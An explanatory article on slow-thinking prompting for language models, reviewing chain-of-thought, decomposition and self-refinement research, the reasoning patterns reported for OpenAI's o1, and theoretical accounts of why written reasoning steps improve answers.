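# Slow-thinking prompting for language models: decomposition, self-refinement and context identification

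## What is slow-thinking prompting?

Slow-thinking prompting means instructing a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to follow a deliberate procedure before it settles on an answer. For example, the model may have to work out what the task requires, divide it into parts, pick out the relevant facts, or check and revise a first attempt. The user changes only the text given to the model, not the model itself.

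A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the system picks one and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text, so everything it has written so far is input for what it writes next.

The prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model, including any instructions on how to work. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) note in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, that some early work used "prompt" only for the item to be processed, such as a word to translate, and called the instruction a "task description", while recent papers use "prompt" for the whole text.

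Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *DynamicMind*, write the process as a formula. For a question *q* and an instruction *T*, the probability that the model gives the answer *y*, made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, is

*P*(*y* | *q*) = *P*(*y*₁ | *T*, *q*; θ) × *P*(*y*₂ | *T*, *q*, *y*₁; θ) × *P*(*y*₃ | *T*, *q*, *y*₁, *y*₂; θ) × …

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. A prompt changes *T* but not θ. An instruction works only by changing which tokens are likely, and the early tokens then change the probabilities of later ones.

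### Direct answers and written steps

A small arithmetic problem illustrates why slow-thinking prompting matters. A school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils, gives 5 pencils to each of 18 pupils and puts a third of the rest in a cupboard. How many are left?

A direct answer is given without any written reasoning before it. In this case, the model would have to produce "36" straight after the question. A stepwise answer includes the intermediate results. Six boxes of 24 make 144 pencils. Eighteen pupils with 5 each take 90, which leaves 54. A third of 54 is 18, and 54 − 18 = 36. When the model calculates the third, the 54 is already part of its input. Mistakes also become part of the input, so a model that wrote 156 for the first product and then did everything else correctly would arrive at 44.

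Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write such steps before its answer, or showing it examples that do. Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced the version with worked examples in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). For most of their arithmetic tests, they wrote eight sample questions, each followed by a few sentences of reasoning and the answer, then added a new question for the model to answer in the same style. In their opening example, the model had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model replied 27 when the sample showed only an answer. When the sample included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer.

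On GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The gains appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored worse than when they answered directly. On problems that need only one step, scores fell or changed very little.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples and added only the sentence "Let's think step by step." They prompted the model twice, first to produce the reasoning and then to give the answer. The second prompt contained the question, the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that the model would finish with a number.

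With a 2022 version of GPT-3, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Worked examples still did better. PaLM's largest model scored 12.5% on GSM8K with direct answers, 43.0% with the sentence alone and 56.9% with worked examples.

Some of the other gains in that paper are less reliable because they depend on the wording used to extract the final answer. Kojima and colleagues ran most of the comparisons with two such wordings. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that draw on general knowledge, adding the sentence raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% with one wording but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with the other. The 12.7% baseline was evidently low because of trouble with the answer format. The arithmetic gains hardly changed between wordings, so they are credible for models of that period. Kojima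 and colleagues report no gain on the commonsense tasks.

### From "step by step" to a procedure

"Let's think step by step" leaves the choice of steps to the model. A slow-thinking prompt prescribes more. DynamicMind, a system for choosing how much reasoning a question deserves, includes a typical one. It is a system prompt, meaning a standing instruction that comes before the user's question, and it begins by telling the model to engage its "System 2 Thinking Mode". Rules follow under three headings:

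- **Problem decomposition.** The model must first identify the main goal, then "Break down into smallest helpful executable units", with one sub-problem per step.
- **Step quality and execution.** Each step gets one to three sentences of explanation, backed by "specific context and supporting details".
- **Step verification.** "After each step, verify the logic and reasoning", the prompt reads, and it asks the model to deal with any errors in the steps that follow.

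The first heading is decomposition, which means dividing a problem into subproblems, solving them and combining the results. The last is a form of self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own output. It is more specifically called intrinsic self-correction, because the model receives no test results or correct answers from outside. Identifying the goal first is also a limited form of systematic analysis, which examines a task's inputs, outputs and constraints before choosing a method. The request for specific context is close to context identification, which picks out or summarises the parts of the input relevant to the question. Schulhoff and colleagues classify thought generation, decomposition and self-criticism as separate families of technique, so a prompt like this one combines several techniques, and a good score would not show which of them had helped.

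On the pencil problem, a model that followed the prompt would write much the same five calculations as before, with a check after each. A useful last check is that the 90 pencils given out, the 18 in the cupboard and the 36 left over add up to 144.

Li and colleagues also wrote a "fast" prompt, which tells the model to give its first thought without reasoning, and a "normal" prompt, which only describes the model as an assistant that gives helpful responses. They tested all three prompts on two small models from 2024. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, with the average number of tokens per response in brackets.

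| System prompt | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 15.1% (10) | 22.0% (8) |
| Normal | 65.1% (377) | 82.2% (405) |
| Slow | 66.1% (646) | 81.6% (488) |

Nearly all of the difference is between the fast prompt and the normal one. The normal prompt does not mention reasoning, yet both models wrote several hundred tokens on a typical mathematics question, so they evidently write out steps by default. Compared with the normal prompt, the elaborate procedure added one percentage point for Llama and subtracted about half a point for Qwen.

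On commonsense questions, by contrast, the normal prompt produced responses of only about 8 and 11 tokens, close to direct answers, and the slow prompt raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points. The gain from a slow-thinking prompt seems to depend a good deal on what the model would have written without it.

### The borrowed terms "fast" and "slow"

The terms "fast thinking" and "slow thinking" come from psychology, and Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) did the most to popularize them. In *Of 2 Minds*, a reprint of the book's first chapter, Kahneman takes the names System 1 and System 2 from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. System 1 works automatically, with little or no effort, as when a person recognizes anger in a face or completes the phrase "bread and…". System 2 covers mental work that takes attention, such as multiplying 17 by 24. During this work, a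 person's pupils dilate until they find the answer or give up.

Kahneman called the two systems "fictitious characters", wrote that neither is located in any one part of the brain, and offered sentences about them as descriptions, not explanations. Psychologists still argue over theories of this kind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) traces these theories to work by Wason and Evans in the 1970s. It keeps the two systems as an organising metaphor but warns against treating them as sharply bounded modules of the mind.

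AI researchers quickly adopted the terms. Kojima and colleagues sorted tasks into "system-1" and "system-2" in 2022, and *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey, describes models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as designed to emulate System 2. The terms are attractive because language models can make the same mistakes as people who answer quickly. When asked the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people quickly answer 10 cents, as did GPT-3. The right answer is 5 cents, which people tend to find when they slow down and work it through.

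But making similar mistakes does not show that models and people work in similar ways. In the formula above, the model produces "slow" and "fast" answers with the same parameters and the same token-by-token process, but a slow answer has more text between the question and the result. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) makes this point in arguing against humanising models. It suggests that smaller steps may make the correct answer more probable at each stage, an explanation that does not rely on human cognition. DynamicMind's fast prompt asks for a "gut feeling", which presumably works because short replies are likely to follow words like that.

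In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) call the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic", and their experiment is a good reason not to rely on it. They had 3,600 AI agents, built on six models from three companies, shop in a simulated online grocery with built-in reasoning either off or set high. Some agents saw a preselected default product, others saw a cue about what other people choose, and a control group saw neither. With more reasoning, the agents followed the default less and the social cue more.

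Halimeh and colleagues see this as consistent with dual-process theory, because social cues work through reflection. It fits poorly with the looser idea that making a model "think slowly" makes it careful in general.

### Instruction, setting and training

When people say that a model "thinks before it answers", they may mean that a user told it to reason, that a developer switched on a reasoning mode, or that the company that built it trained it to reason. The resulting text can look very similar in all three cases.

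Slow-thinking prompting uses instructions to elicit reasoning, as in work from Wei and colleagues to DynamicMind. It works on ordinary models and leaves their parameters unchanged, and the reasoning normally appears in the visible answer.

Training changes a model's parameters. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. *A Survey of Slow Thinking-based Reasoning LLMs using Reinforced Learning* (Pan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the main method, reinforcement learning. The model produces attempts at a problem, and a fixed rule or a second model scores them, either on the final answer alone or on the individual steps. Training then adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. Before reinforcement learning, many developers train the model on written reasoning that people have selected.

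Later work on slow thinking followed the example of OpenAI's o1, which appeared in preview in September 2024. OpenAI states in *Reasoning best practices* that it trained this series of models "to think longer and harder". Researchers later distinguished six reasoning procedures in o1's output.

A setting controls how much of that trained behaviour each request gets. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, written for the GPT-5.5 generation, lists effort levels from "none" to "xhigh". The model generates anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which the user pays for but sees at most in summary. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes five levels, from "low" to "max", and even at the highest level the model may skip reasoning on an easy request. Anthropic says this adaptive thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2.

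Anthropic's software writes the chosen effort level into the prompt, so the setting reaches the model as text, just as an instruction does. The difference is presumably that the model has been trained to respond to the setting. An ordinary sentence has a weaker effect. Anthropic reports that adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message encourages reasoning, but that "Answer directly without deliberating." did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort and above. The company advises developers to choose the effort level first and to use wording only if that isn't enough.

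In 2022, testing a model with and without "Let's think step by step" compared reasoned answers with direct ones. On a reasoning model with its reasoning switched on, the same test compares two sets of reasoned answers, so a null result would be weak evidence about whether reasoning helps. The success of o1 also does not show that a paragraph of instructions could get the same performance out of an ordinary model. For its own reasoning models, OpenAI recommends a clear goal, firm constraints and a defined output, "without prescribing every intermediate step", whereas slow-thinking prompts tend to prescribe those steps.

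## Which reasoning procedures were found in OpenAI's o1?

A month after o1-preview appeared, *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) described six patterns in its reasoning. A slow-thinking prompt can ask an ordinary model for most of them. Wu and colleagues tried something close to this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time without built-in reasoning, but it mostly failed to produce the same results as o1.

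They used four benchmarks:

- HotpotQA, 274 questions that require facts from several documents
- Collie, 226 requests for text that obeys exact constraints, such as a list of banned words
- USACO, 139 programming problems from the bronze level of the USA Computing Olympiad
- AIME, 90 problems from the 2022 to 2024 editions of a mathematics exam for strong American high school students

The researchers removed every HotpotQA and Collie item that more than two of four other models answered correctly, which helps explain the low scores on HotpotQA. They say they also picked USACO problems that were hard for several models.

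### The six patterns

Four of the six are already familiar: systematic analysis, context identification, self-refinement, and divide and conquer, which is decomposition under another name. In o1, systematic analysis leads to a choice of algorithm and data structures, and self-refinement takes place during the reasoning. The other two patterns are:

- Method reuse: o1 recognises a version of a classic problem, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and applies the known solution.
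- Emphasising constraints: when the output has to meet conditions, o1 keeps restating them as it reasons.

The USACO case is a good example of systematic analysis. A farmer has up to 100 cows to milk. Some must keep a given order, others have a fixed place in the queue, and the program has to find the earliest possible place for cow 1. o1's reasoning began with how these constraints limit the queue. Its answer then listed the constraints, along with the rule that no two cows share a place, before proposing an approach.

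The AIME case comes closest to divide and conquer. The task was to find the largest possible difference between the 16th and 76th of 100 numbers in ascending order, given that the numbers add up to 0 and their absolute values add up to 1. The negative numbers must therefore total −1/2 and the positive ones 1/2. o1 made the 16th number as low as possible, which is −1/32 if the lowest 16 numbers share the negative total equally, and the 76th as high as possible, which is 1/50 if the top 25 share the positive total equally. The difference is 41/800. The required answer was the numerator plus the denominator, and o1 correctly gave 841. Wu and colleagues say that o1 also often used method reuse on AIME, going straight to a standard solution.

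The paper's example of context identification is a HotpotQA question that asks which film inspired the attraction two before Jimmy Fallon's *Tonight Show* ride at Universal Studios. o1 found in the documents that this ride replaced *Twister*, which had replaced a *Ghostbusters* show, and it answered correctly. It also summarised irrelevant passages about *Waterworld* and a planned ride at Epcot.

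In the Collie example, o1 had to write a three-sentence paragraph without the words "be", "of" or "is". Its reasoning repeatedly mentioned the bans and included a note that "hues of pink and orange" needed rephrasing. Flagging that phrase could count as emphasising constraints or as self-refinement, so the categories overlap even in the paper's own examples.

### How reliable are the labels?

OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning and shows users a model-generated summary, according to its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The cases in the o1 study are short paragraphs under headings such as "Mapping out constraints", so Wu and colleagues were evidently labelling summaries. A summary may leave out a failed attempt or make a messy search look orderly.

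They counted patterns in 20 to 30 samples per benchmark. If a pattern turned up in half of 25 samples, its true rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. They also don't report agreement between labellers, which can be poor for this kind of work. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.29 for labels of reasoning style in reasoning models, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Labelling separate signals in the text, instead of choosing one overall style, raised kappa to 0.48. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) takes a similar approach on a larger scale. Two AI models divided 3,376 pieces of reasoning into spans and gave each span a label, so one solution could contain many patterns.

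Wu and colleagues are also inconsistent about which reasoning patterns were most common. In their introduction and conclusion, they name self-refinement and divide and conquer. In their results section, they report that systematic analysis and divide and conquer appear most often, but then infer that self-refinement and divide and conquer are crucial to o1's performance. They publish the counts only as charts.

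The evidence for the main patterns is stronger, and o1 very probably did divide problems and correct itself. OpenAI says that reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break down tricky steps and try another approach when one isn't working. Its announcement also included some unsummarised examples of o1's reasoning. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, used these to list six behaviours: problem analysis, task decomposition, task completion, alternative proposal, self-evaluation and self-correction. This list differs from the earlier one, and both have six entries by coincidence. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, analysed eight of the examples and took words like "wait" and "alternatively" as signs of reflection. They explained why such reasoning works only as a hypothesis.

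### Did the same procedures help GPT-4o?

Wu and colleagues compared o1 with GPT-4o, used alone and with several added procedures. Scores are percentages, and the overall score is an average over the four benchmarks.

| Model and method | Overall | HotpotQA | Collie | USACO | AIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 34.32 | 14.59 | 34.07 | 44.60 | 44.00 |
| o1-mini | 35.77 | 15.32 | 53.53 | 12.23 | 62.00 |
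| GPT-4o | 18.44 | 13.14 | 43.36 | 5.04 | 12.22 |
| GPT-4o, best of 8 answers | 19.04 | 16.42 | 38.50 | 7.91 | 13.33 |
| GPT-4o, Self-Refine | 5.62 | 13.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.23 |
| GPT-4o, step-wise best-of-N (N = 1) | 6.09 | 13.50 | 5.31 | 0.00 | 5.56 |
| GPT-4o, step-wise best-of-N (N = 4) | 9.79 | 15.69 | 19.55 | 0.00 | 7.78 |
| GPT-4o, agent workflow | 24.70 | 14.96 | 46.07 | 22.22 | 15.56 |

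The table has some errors or undisclosed differences in method. The four scores for step-wise best-of-N with N = 4 average about 10.76, not 9.79. A score of 44% on AIME would mean 39.6 correct answers out of 90, so o1-preview cannot have made exactly one attempt at each problem. Neither discrepancy changes the overall pattern of results.

Self-Refine has GPT-4o criticise and rewrite its own answer. In Wu and colleagues' table, this lowers the score on three of the four tasks, although they describe it as a slight improvement on most. The one rise, on HotpotQA, is 0.11 points, which is less than one question out of 274. The scores of zero on Collie and USACO are suspicious. GPT-4o met Collie's constraints 43% of the time without Self-Refine, and it is hard to believe that every revision broke them. Wu and colleagues suspect that responses drifted from the required format during revision, which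 could explain the USACO zero as well. If so, the zeros are weak evidence about whether GPT-4o can improve its reasoning, though they do show that repeated revision can ruin usable answers.

Step-wise best-of-N is closer to divide and conquer. GPT-4o splits the problem into subproblems, writes N answers to each, and picks the best before moving on. With N = 1 there is no choice to make, so the method is nearly plain decomposition, and it scored a third of what GPT-4o scored when answering directly. Wu and colleagues attribute this to long intermediate text that leads the model away from the original question. But the intermediate steps averaged only 260 to 450 tokens, which is short for GPT-4o, so I would give at least as much weight to format problems and to early errors that carry through to the end.

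The agent workflow was the only added procedure that clearly helped. It also divides tasks into smaller ones, but it came with tools and with prompts written for each domain. For USACO and AIME, Wu and colleagues used ready-made assistants called "code copilot" and "math solver". More than two thirds of the total gain came from USACO. Wu and colleagues credit the domain-specific prompts for the gain, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the prompts from that of the tools.

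The scores also fit poorly with the idea that o1's typical patterns explain its success. Context identification and emphasising constraints were characteristic of o1 on HotpotQA and Collie. On HotpotQA, o1-preview got 40 questions right, compared with 36 for GPT-4o and 45 for GPT-4o with the best of eight answers. On Collie, o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o. o1's large gains were in programming and mathematics, where Wu and colleagues found that it mostly used divide and conquer and method reuse.

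How often o1 uses a reasoning pattern is weak evidence that the pattern improves its performance. Wu and colleagues did not count patterns in GPT-4o's answers, or compare the patterns in o1's correct and wrong solutions. Almost any competent attempt at a programming problem involves looking at the inputs and splitting up the work, so GPT-4o may have done both and still failed. They did compare the length of o1's reasoning, which was similar for correct and wrong answers to the same kind of task.

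Another result suggests that recognising a correct answer is also an important skill, one that a list of procedures leaves out. When a person chose among GPT-4o's answers on HotpotQA, accuracy reached 33%, but it stayed under 15% when automatic judges, including GPT-4o itself, did the choosing. GPT-4o often produced a right answer but failed to recognise it, which seriously handicaps any procedure that relies on self-checking.

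### Later classifications

Wu and colleagues chose their categories by reading o1's output. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to derive theirs from the data instead of choosing them. GPT-4o proposed 4,057 contrasts between ways of reasoning, based on the output of three open reasoning models. The team then converted each contrast into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped similar ones into six categories, including top-down versus bottom-up analysis and different approaches to verification.

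Four human judges found the resulting analyses reasonable in 92–97% of cases, compared with 51% for a set of four predefined behaviours. But the groups changed with the tasks. Safety tests, for example, produced a contrast between preventing risk and engaging with it, so there is probably no fixed number of reasoning patterns.

Lee and colleagues also told models to use the patterns that most often accompanied correct answers. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 72.7% to 79.1%. But they retried only the questions a model had first got wrong, so the score could not fall, and a user who doesn't know which answers are wrong cannot do the same.

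Another of their experiments suggests that some patterns are by-products of training. They trained models on the same mathematics problems in two formats. Models trained on open-ended questions wrote "wait" 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 times for those trained on multiple-choice versions. Question format affected reasoning style far more than subject matter did.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Pattern Selection Optimization*, used much broader categories. They classified about 98% of the reasoning they sampled from seven models as a direct solution, reflection and verification, or exploration of multiple solutions. Their classification prompt allows only one label per solution and defines a direct solution as step-by-step work without checking. Decomposition therefore counts as a direct solution, and the 98% figure is high partly because there were so few categories.

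They then added a sentence to the prompt asking for one of the three patterns, and no pattern was best in every case. Most models used reflection by default, but asking for it lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 53.3% to 47.5%. Asking the same model to explore several solutions raised its AIME score to 55.0% but lowered its GPQA score from 40.5% to 38.6%.

Wang and colleagues concluded that models should learn to choose among reasoning patterns. During training, they tried several patterns on each problem and reinforced the one with the best results, which raised average scores by 0.8 to 3.2 points across four models. Choosing the best pattern may not have caused these gains, because most of their comparisons use a penalty that the main version leaves out. When both versions used the penalty, choosing the best pattern raised one model's score by 0.8 points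 and lowered another's by 1.3.

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compares 192,000 pieces of model reasoning with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. Models had nearly all of the 28 elements of reasoning studied, but differed from people in when they used them and how they checked the results. Prompting the strongest models with guidance based on the structure of successful reasoning raised their accuracy by 9.7 points on ill-structured problems. Successful attempts are a better starting point for such guidance than whatever a model does most often. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) likewise measures how common a behaviour is separately from how closely it is associated with success.

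### Testing whether a behaviour matters

A behaviour may be associated with success only because it is more common on easier problems. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by changing the behaviour experimentally. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

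Qwen had shown more of four behaviours from the start: verification, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. Gandhi and colleagues therefore trained Llama briefly on sample solutions that contained these behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama matched or beat Qwen. Samples with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed these behaviours. Training on samples padded with meaningless tokens left Llama at about 30–35%, so the improvement came from the behaviours and not just the extra length.

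This is much stronger causal evidence than a count of patterns in o1, but it concerns how well a model learns from further training, not how well it responds to a prompt. It also supports some behaviours more than others. When the samples included all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but reduced subgoal setting, the behaviour most like divide and conquer. Countdown may simply reward trial and error more than planning, and Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful behaviours to vary by task.

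## Why can written steps improve an answer?

A model derives its written steps from the question and the parameters it already has, so the steps add no outside information. Researchers have offered three main explanations for why they can still help. Steps may let the model do more computation in sequence, make a task easier to learn, or replace one hard choice with several easier ones.

### More computation in sequence

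Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with a stack of layers. Each layer updates every position in the text using information from earlier positions. A layer processes all positions in parallel, but it needs the results of the layer below. A model with 60 layers can therefore do about 60 rounds of work in sequence before it writes a token, however long the question is.

Writing a step gets around this limit because the new token becomes input to the first round. The model can then start its next 60 rounds from a result that took 60 rounds to reach. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the written reasoning.

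Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the third, and someone swaps pairs of cups many times. A model that writes steps can record the ball's position after each swap. If the cups at positions 3 and 5 are swapped, the ball moves to 5. Swapping 1 and 2 next leaves it there, and then swapping 2 and 5 moves it to 2. Each step requires only the ball's previous position and the current swap.

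A model that answers directly has to process the whole series in one pass. It could combine neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then keep combining the results in pairs, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But longer series need more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

Computer scientists express this difference with two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹. Both are defined by circuits of simple logic gates in which the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

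- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. A gate may take any number of inputs, and some gates report whether most of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹ allows only two inputs per gate, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as in the method of combining swaps in pairs.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most researchers believe that the reverse is false, but this is unproved, and the results below depend on it. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer without written steps inside TC⁰.

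Tracking five cups is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, meaning that a fixed-depth circuit for it would give fixed-depth circuits for every other problem in the class. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore concludes that a transformer cannot track five cups through a long series of moves if it answers directly, but can if it writes a number of steps proportional to the number of moves. With four cups, a fixed number of layers is enough because the possible rearrangements have a simpler structure.

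They also trained small transformers on a version in which each move could rearrange all five items. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing. Models that wrote out the arrangement after each move learned the task well. A third group was trained to predict the intermediate arrangements but could not write them down before answering. This group got much the same information but still did badly, which is good evidence that the writing itself mattered. On addition with remainders, which suits parallel computation, the same kind of training was enough for inputs of moderate length.

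Feng and colleagues proved similar results for two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and a realistic width can do either task directly for inputs of every length. With written steps, five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations. The obstacle is how much of the work must be done in order, not the total amount. In their experiments, which also covered two standard programming problems, models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. Models trained on written steps learned the tasks and handled inputs longer than those in training.

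The number of steps also matters. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how it affects what a transformer can compute for an input of *n* tokens.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at most, with no known concrete example |
| About *n* | Any process with a fixed set of states, such as the cups |
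| About *n*² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log *n* is about 10 and *n*² is a million. So on long serial problems, a prompt that asks for a five- or ten-line plan adds very little computing power unless the model then writes out the work.

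These theorems concern what a transformer could do with the right parameters. They don't show that training finds those parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume idealised forms of attention, the operation that collects information from earlier positions, and a small change to the standard design.

The impossibility results have a different weakness. They guarantee failure only on sufficiently long inputs and give no practical estimate of how long that is. The pencil problem needs five short calculations, and a model with dozens of layers may well be able to do them in a single pass. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition problems in mathematics. It got 45% right when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% with 12,000 tokens for reasoning. Many of these problems take only a few lines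 to solve, so a strict limit on depth is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### Easier learning

Another explanation is that written steps join facts that rarely occur together in training text. Biographies of Nikola Tesla give his age when he died, and chemistry books list the elements by atomic number, but hardly any text names the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. A model that first writes "Tesla died at 86" then needs only the common fact that element 86 is radon. Prystawski, Li and Goodman made this kind of argument in *Why think step by step?* (2023), attributing the value of reasoning to "the locality of experience".

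Questions about well-known facts are a poor test of this idea, because a model may have memorised the answer instead of combining the facts. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could combine two of these facts if they wrote out the steps, but not if they answered directly.

This fits the locality explanation, but in the same experiments the models could sometimes join an invented fact to a real one without written steps, even though those two facts had never occurred together either. How well the model has learned each fact probably matters too.

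Newer models are better at combining facts without written steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions like the Tesla one, in which each answer leads to the next fact. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-fact questions correctly, compared with 60% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's score fell to 34% with three facts, and every model was at or near chance with four.

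Accuracy depended heavily on the order of the steps. Gemini got 89% right when it had to add two remembered numbers, such as an age and an atomic number, but 36% when it had to add two numbers and then name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Opus 4.5 fell from 85.7% to 7.3% on the same two tasks. Naming an element from its number is easy as a separate question, so the difficulty seems to be in looking up a fact that depends on an earlier result.

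A shortage of layers is probably not the only cause. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the whole question, Opus 4.5 followed chains of three facts perfectly. When it had to recall the facts from memory, it did worse on chains of two than the older Opus 4, which scored 31%. Matching entries in a table is easier than recalling a fact, but the result shows that the model could do three dependent lookups in one pass.

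Smaller steps may also take fewer examples to learn. *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs* (Kang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares the sizes of the lookup tables a model would need. The pencil problem contains five numbers. If each could take 100 values, a table of direct answers would have 100⁵ rows, or 10 billion. Five calculations on two numbers each would need only five tables of 10,000 rows each, if each intermediate result also had at most 100 possible values.

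Neural networks can learn rules that are much more compact than tables, so the comparison is rough. To test it, Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on problems from GSM8K. The model did substantially better after 1,000 examples with written solutions than after 7,000 with answers alone. As they acknowledge, each written solution contains much more information than a bare answer, so the experiment partly compares richer data with poorer data. The cups experiment controls for this difference better, but its task is much more artificial.

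GSM8K is also well suited to written steps. Kang and colleagues checked 50 of its problems and found that 49 could be solved as a chain in which each step has only one unknown. The benefit may be smaller on tasks where the next step is hard to identify.

### One hard choice or several easier ones

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat a question as a choice among *N* possible answers. They argue that the probability of a wrong choice is proportional to

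*N*^(2/*d*) × *D*^(−1/*d*)

where *D* is the number of training examples and *d* is the "intrinsic dimension", roughly the number of independent ways in which inputs can vary.

A task with more possible answers is harder for two reasons. First, each answer has fewer training examples, so a new question tends to be further from the nearest example with the same answer. Second, the regions for different answers lie closer together, so the model's output has to change more sharply between them. Each effect contributes a factor of *N*^(1/*d*).

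Now suppose that the model makes *n* choices in a row with *m* options each, where *m*^*n* = *N*. The probability of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the probabilities of a mistake at each step, and this sum is proportional to *n* × *m*^(2/*d*). The table shows the results for 4,096 possible answers and *d* = 4, leaving out the factor for training data, which is the same in every row.

| Steps | Options per step | Relative error |
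| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 17 |

Most of the gain comes from the first split. After about four steps the error rises again, because each new step adds more risk of error than it removes from the other steps. In general, the best number of options per step is *e*^(*d*/2), about 7.4 here, and the best number of steps is (2/*d*) × ln *N*, about 4.2. If a question has only four possible answers, splitting the choice into two steps raises the relative error from 2 to 2.8.

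Nadgir and colleagues also predict that more capable models need fewer steps, because their internal states capture more of the dimensions that matter.

The support for this theory is uneven. The formula for a single choice gives an upper limit on the error, but the paper uses it as the actual error when comparing direct answers with steps. In a test on image classification, error grew as a power of the number of classes, as predicted. But the fitted curve implied a dimension of 6.45, which the paper calls close to an earlier estimate of 15 ± 5. The theory also assumes that the plausible next steps have already been identified and the model only has to choose among them.

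In small transformers trained on artificial logic problems, extra steps hurt when each step had few options and helped when it had many, as predicted. To test existing language models, Nadgir and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning with five prompts, ranging from one that asked for only the important steps to one that told the model to explain every step and check it twice. Qwen2.5-7B made the fewest errors with reasoning of intermediate length, both on GSM8K and on the harder problems in MATH-500. DeepSeek-V3 did the same on most groups of AIME problems, but the hardest group had no clear best length. The researchers had also chosen the groups to make the pattern as clear as possible.

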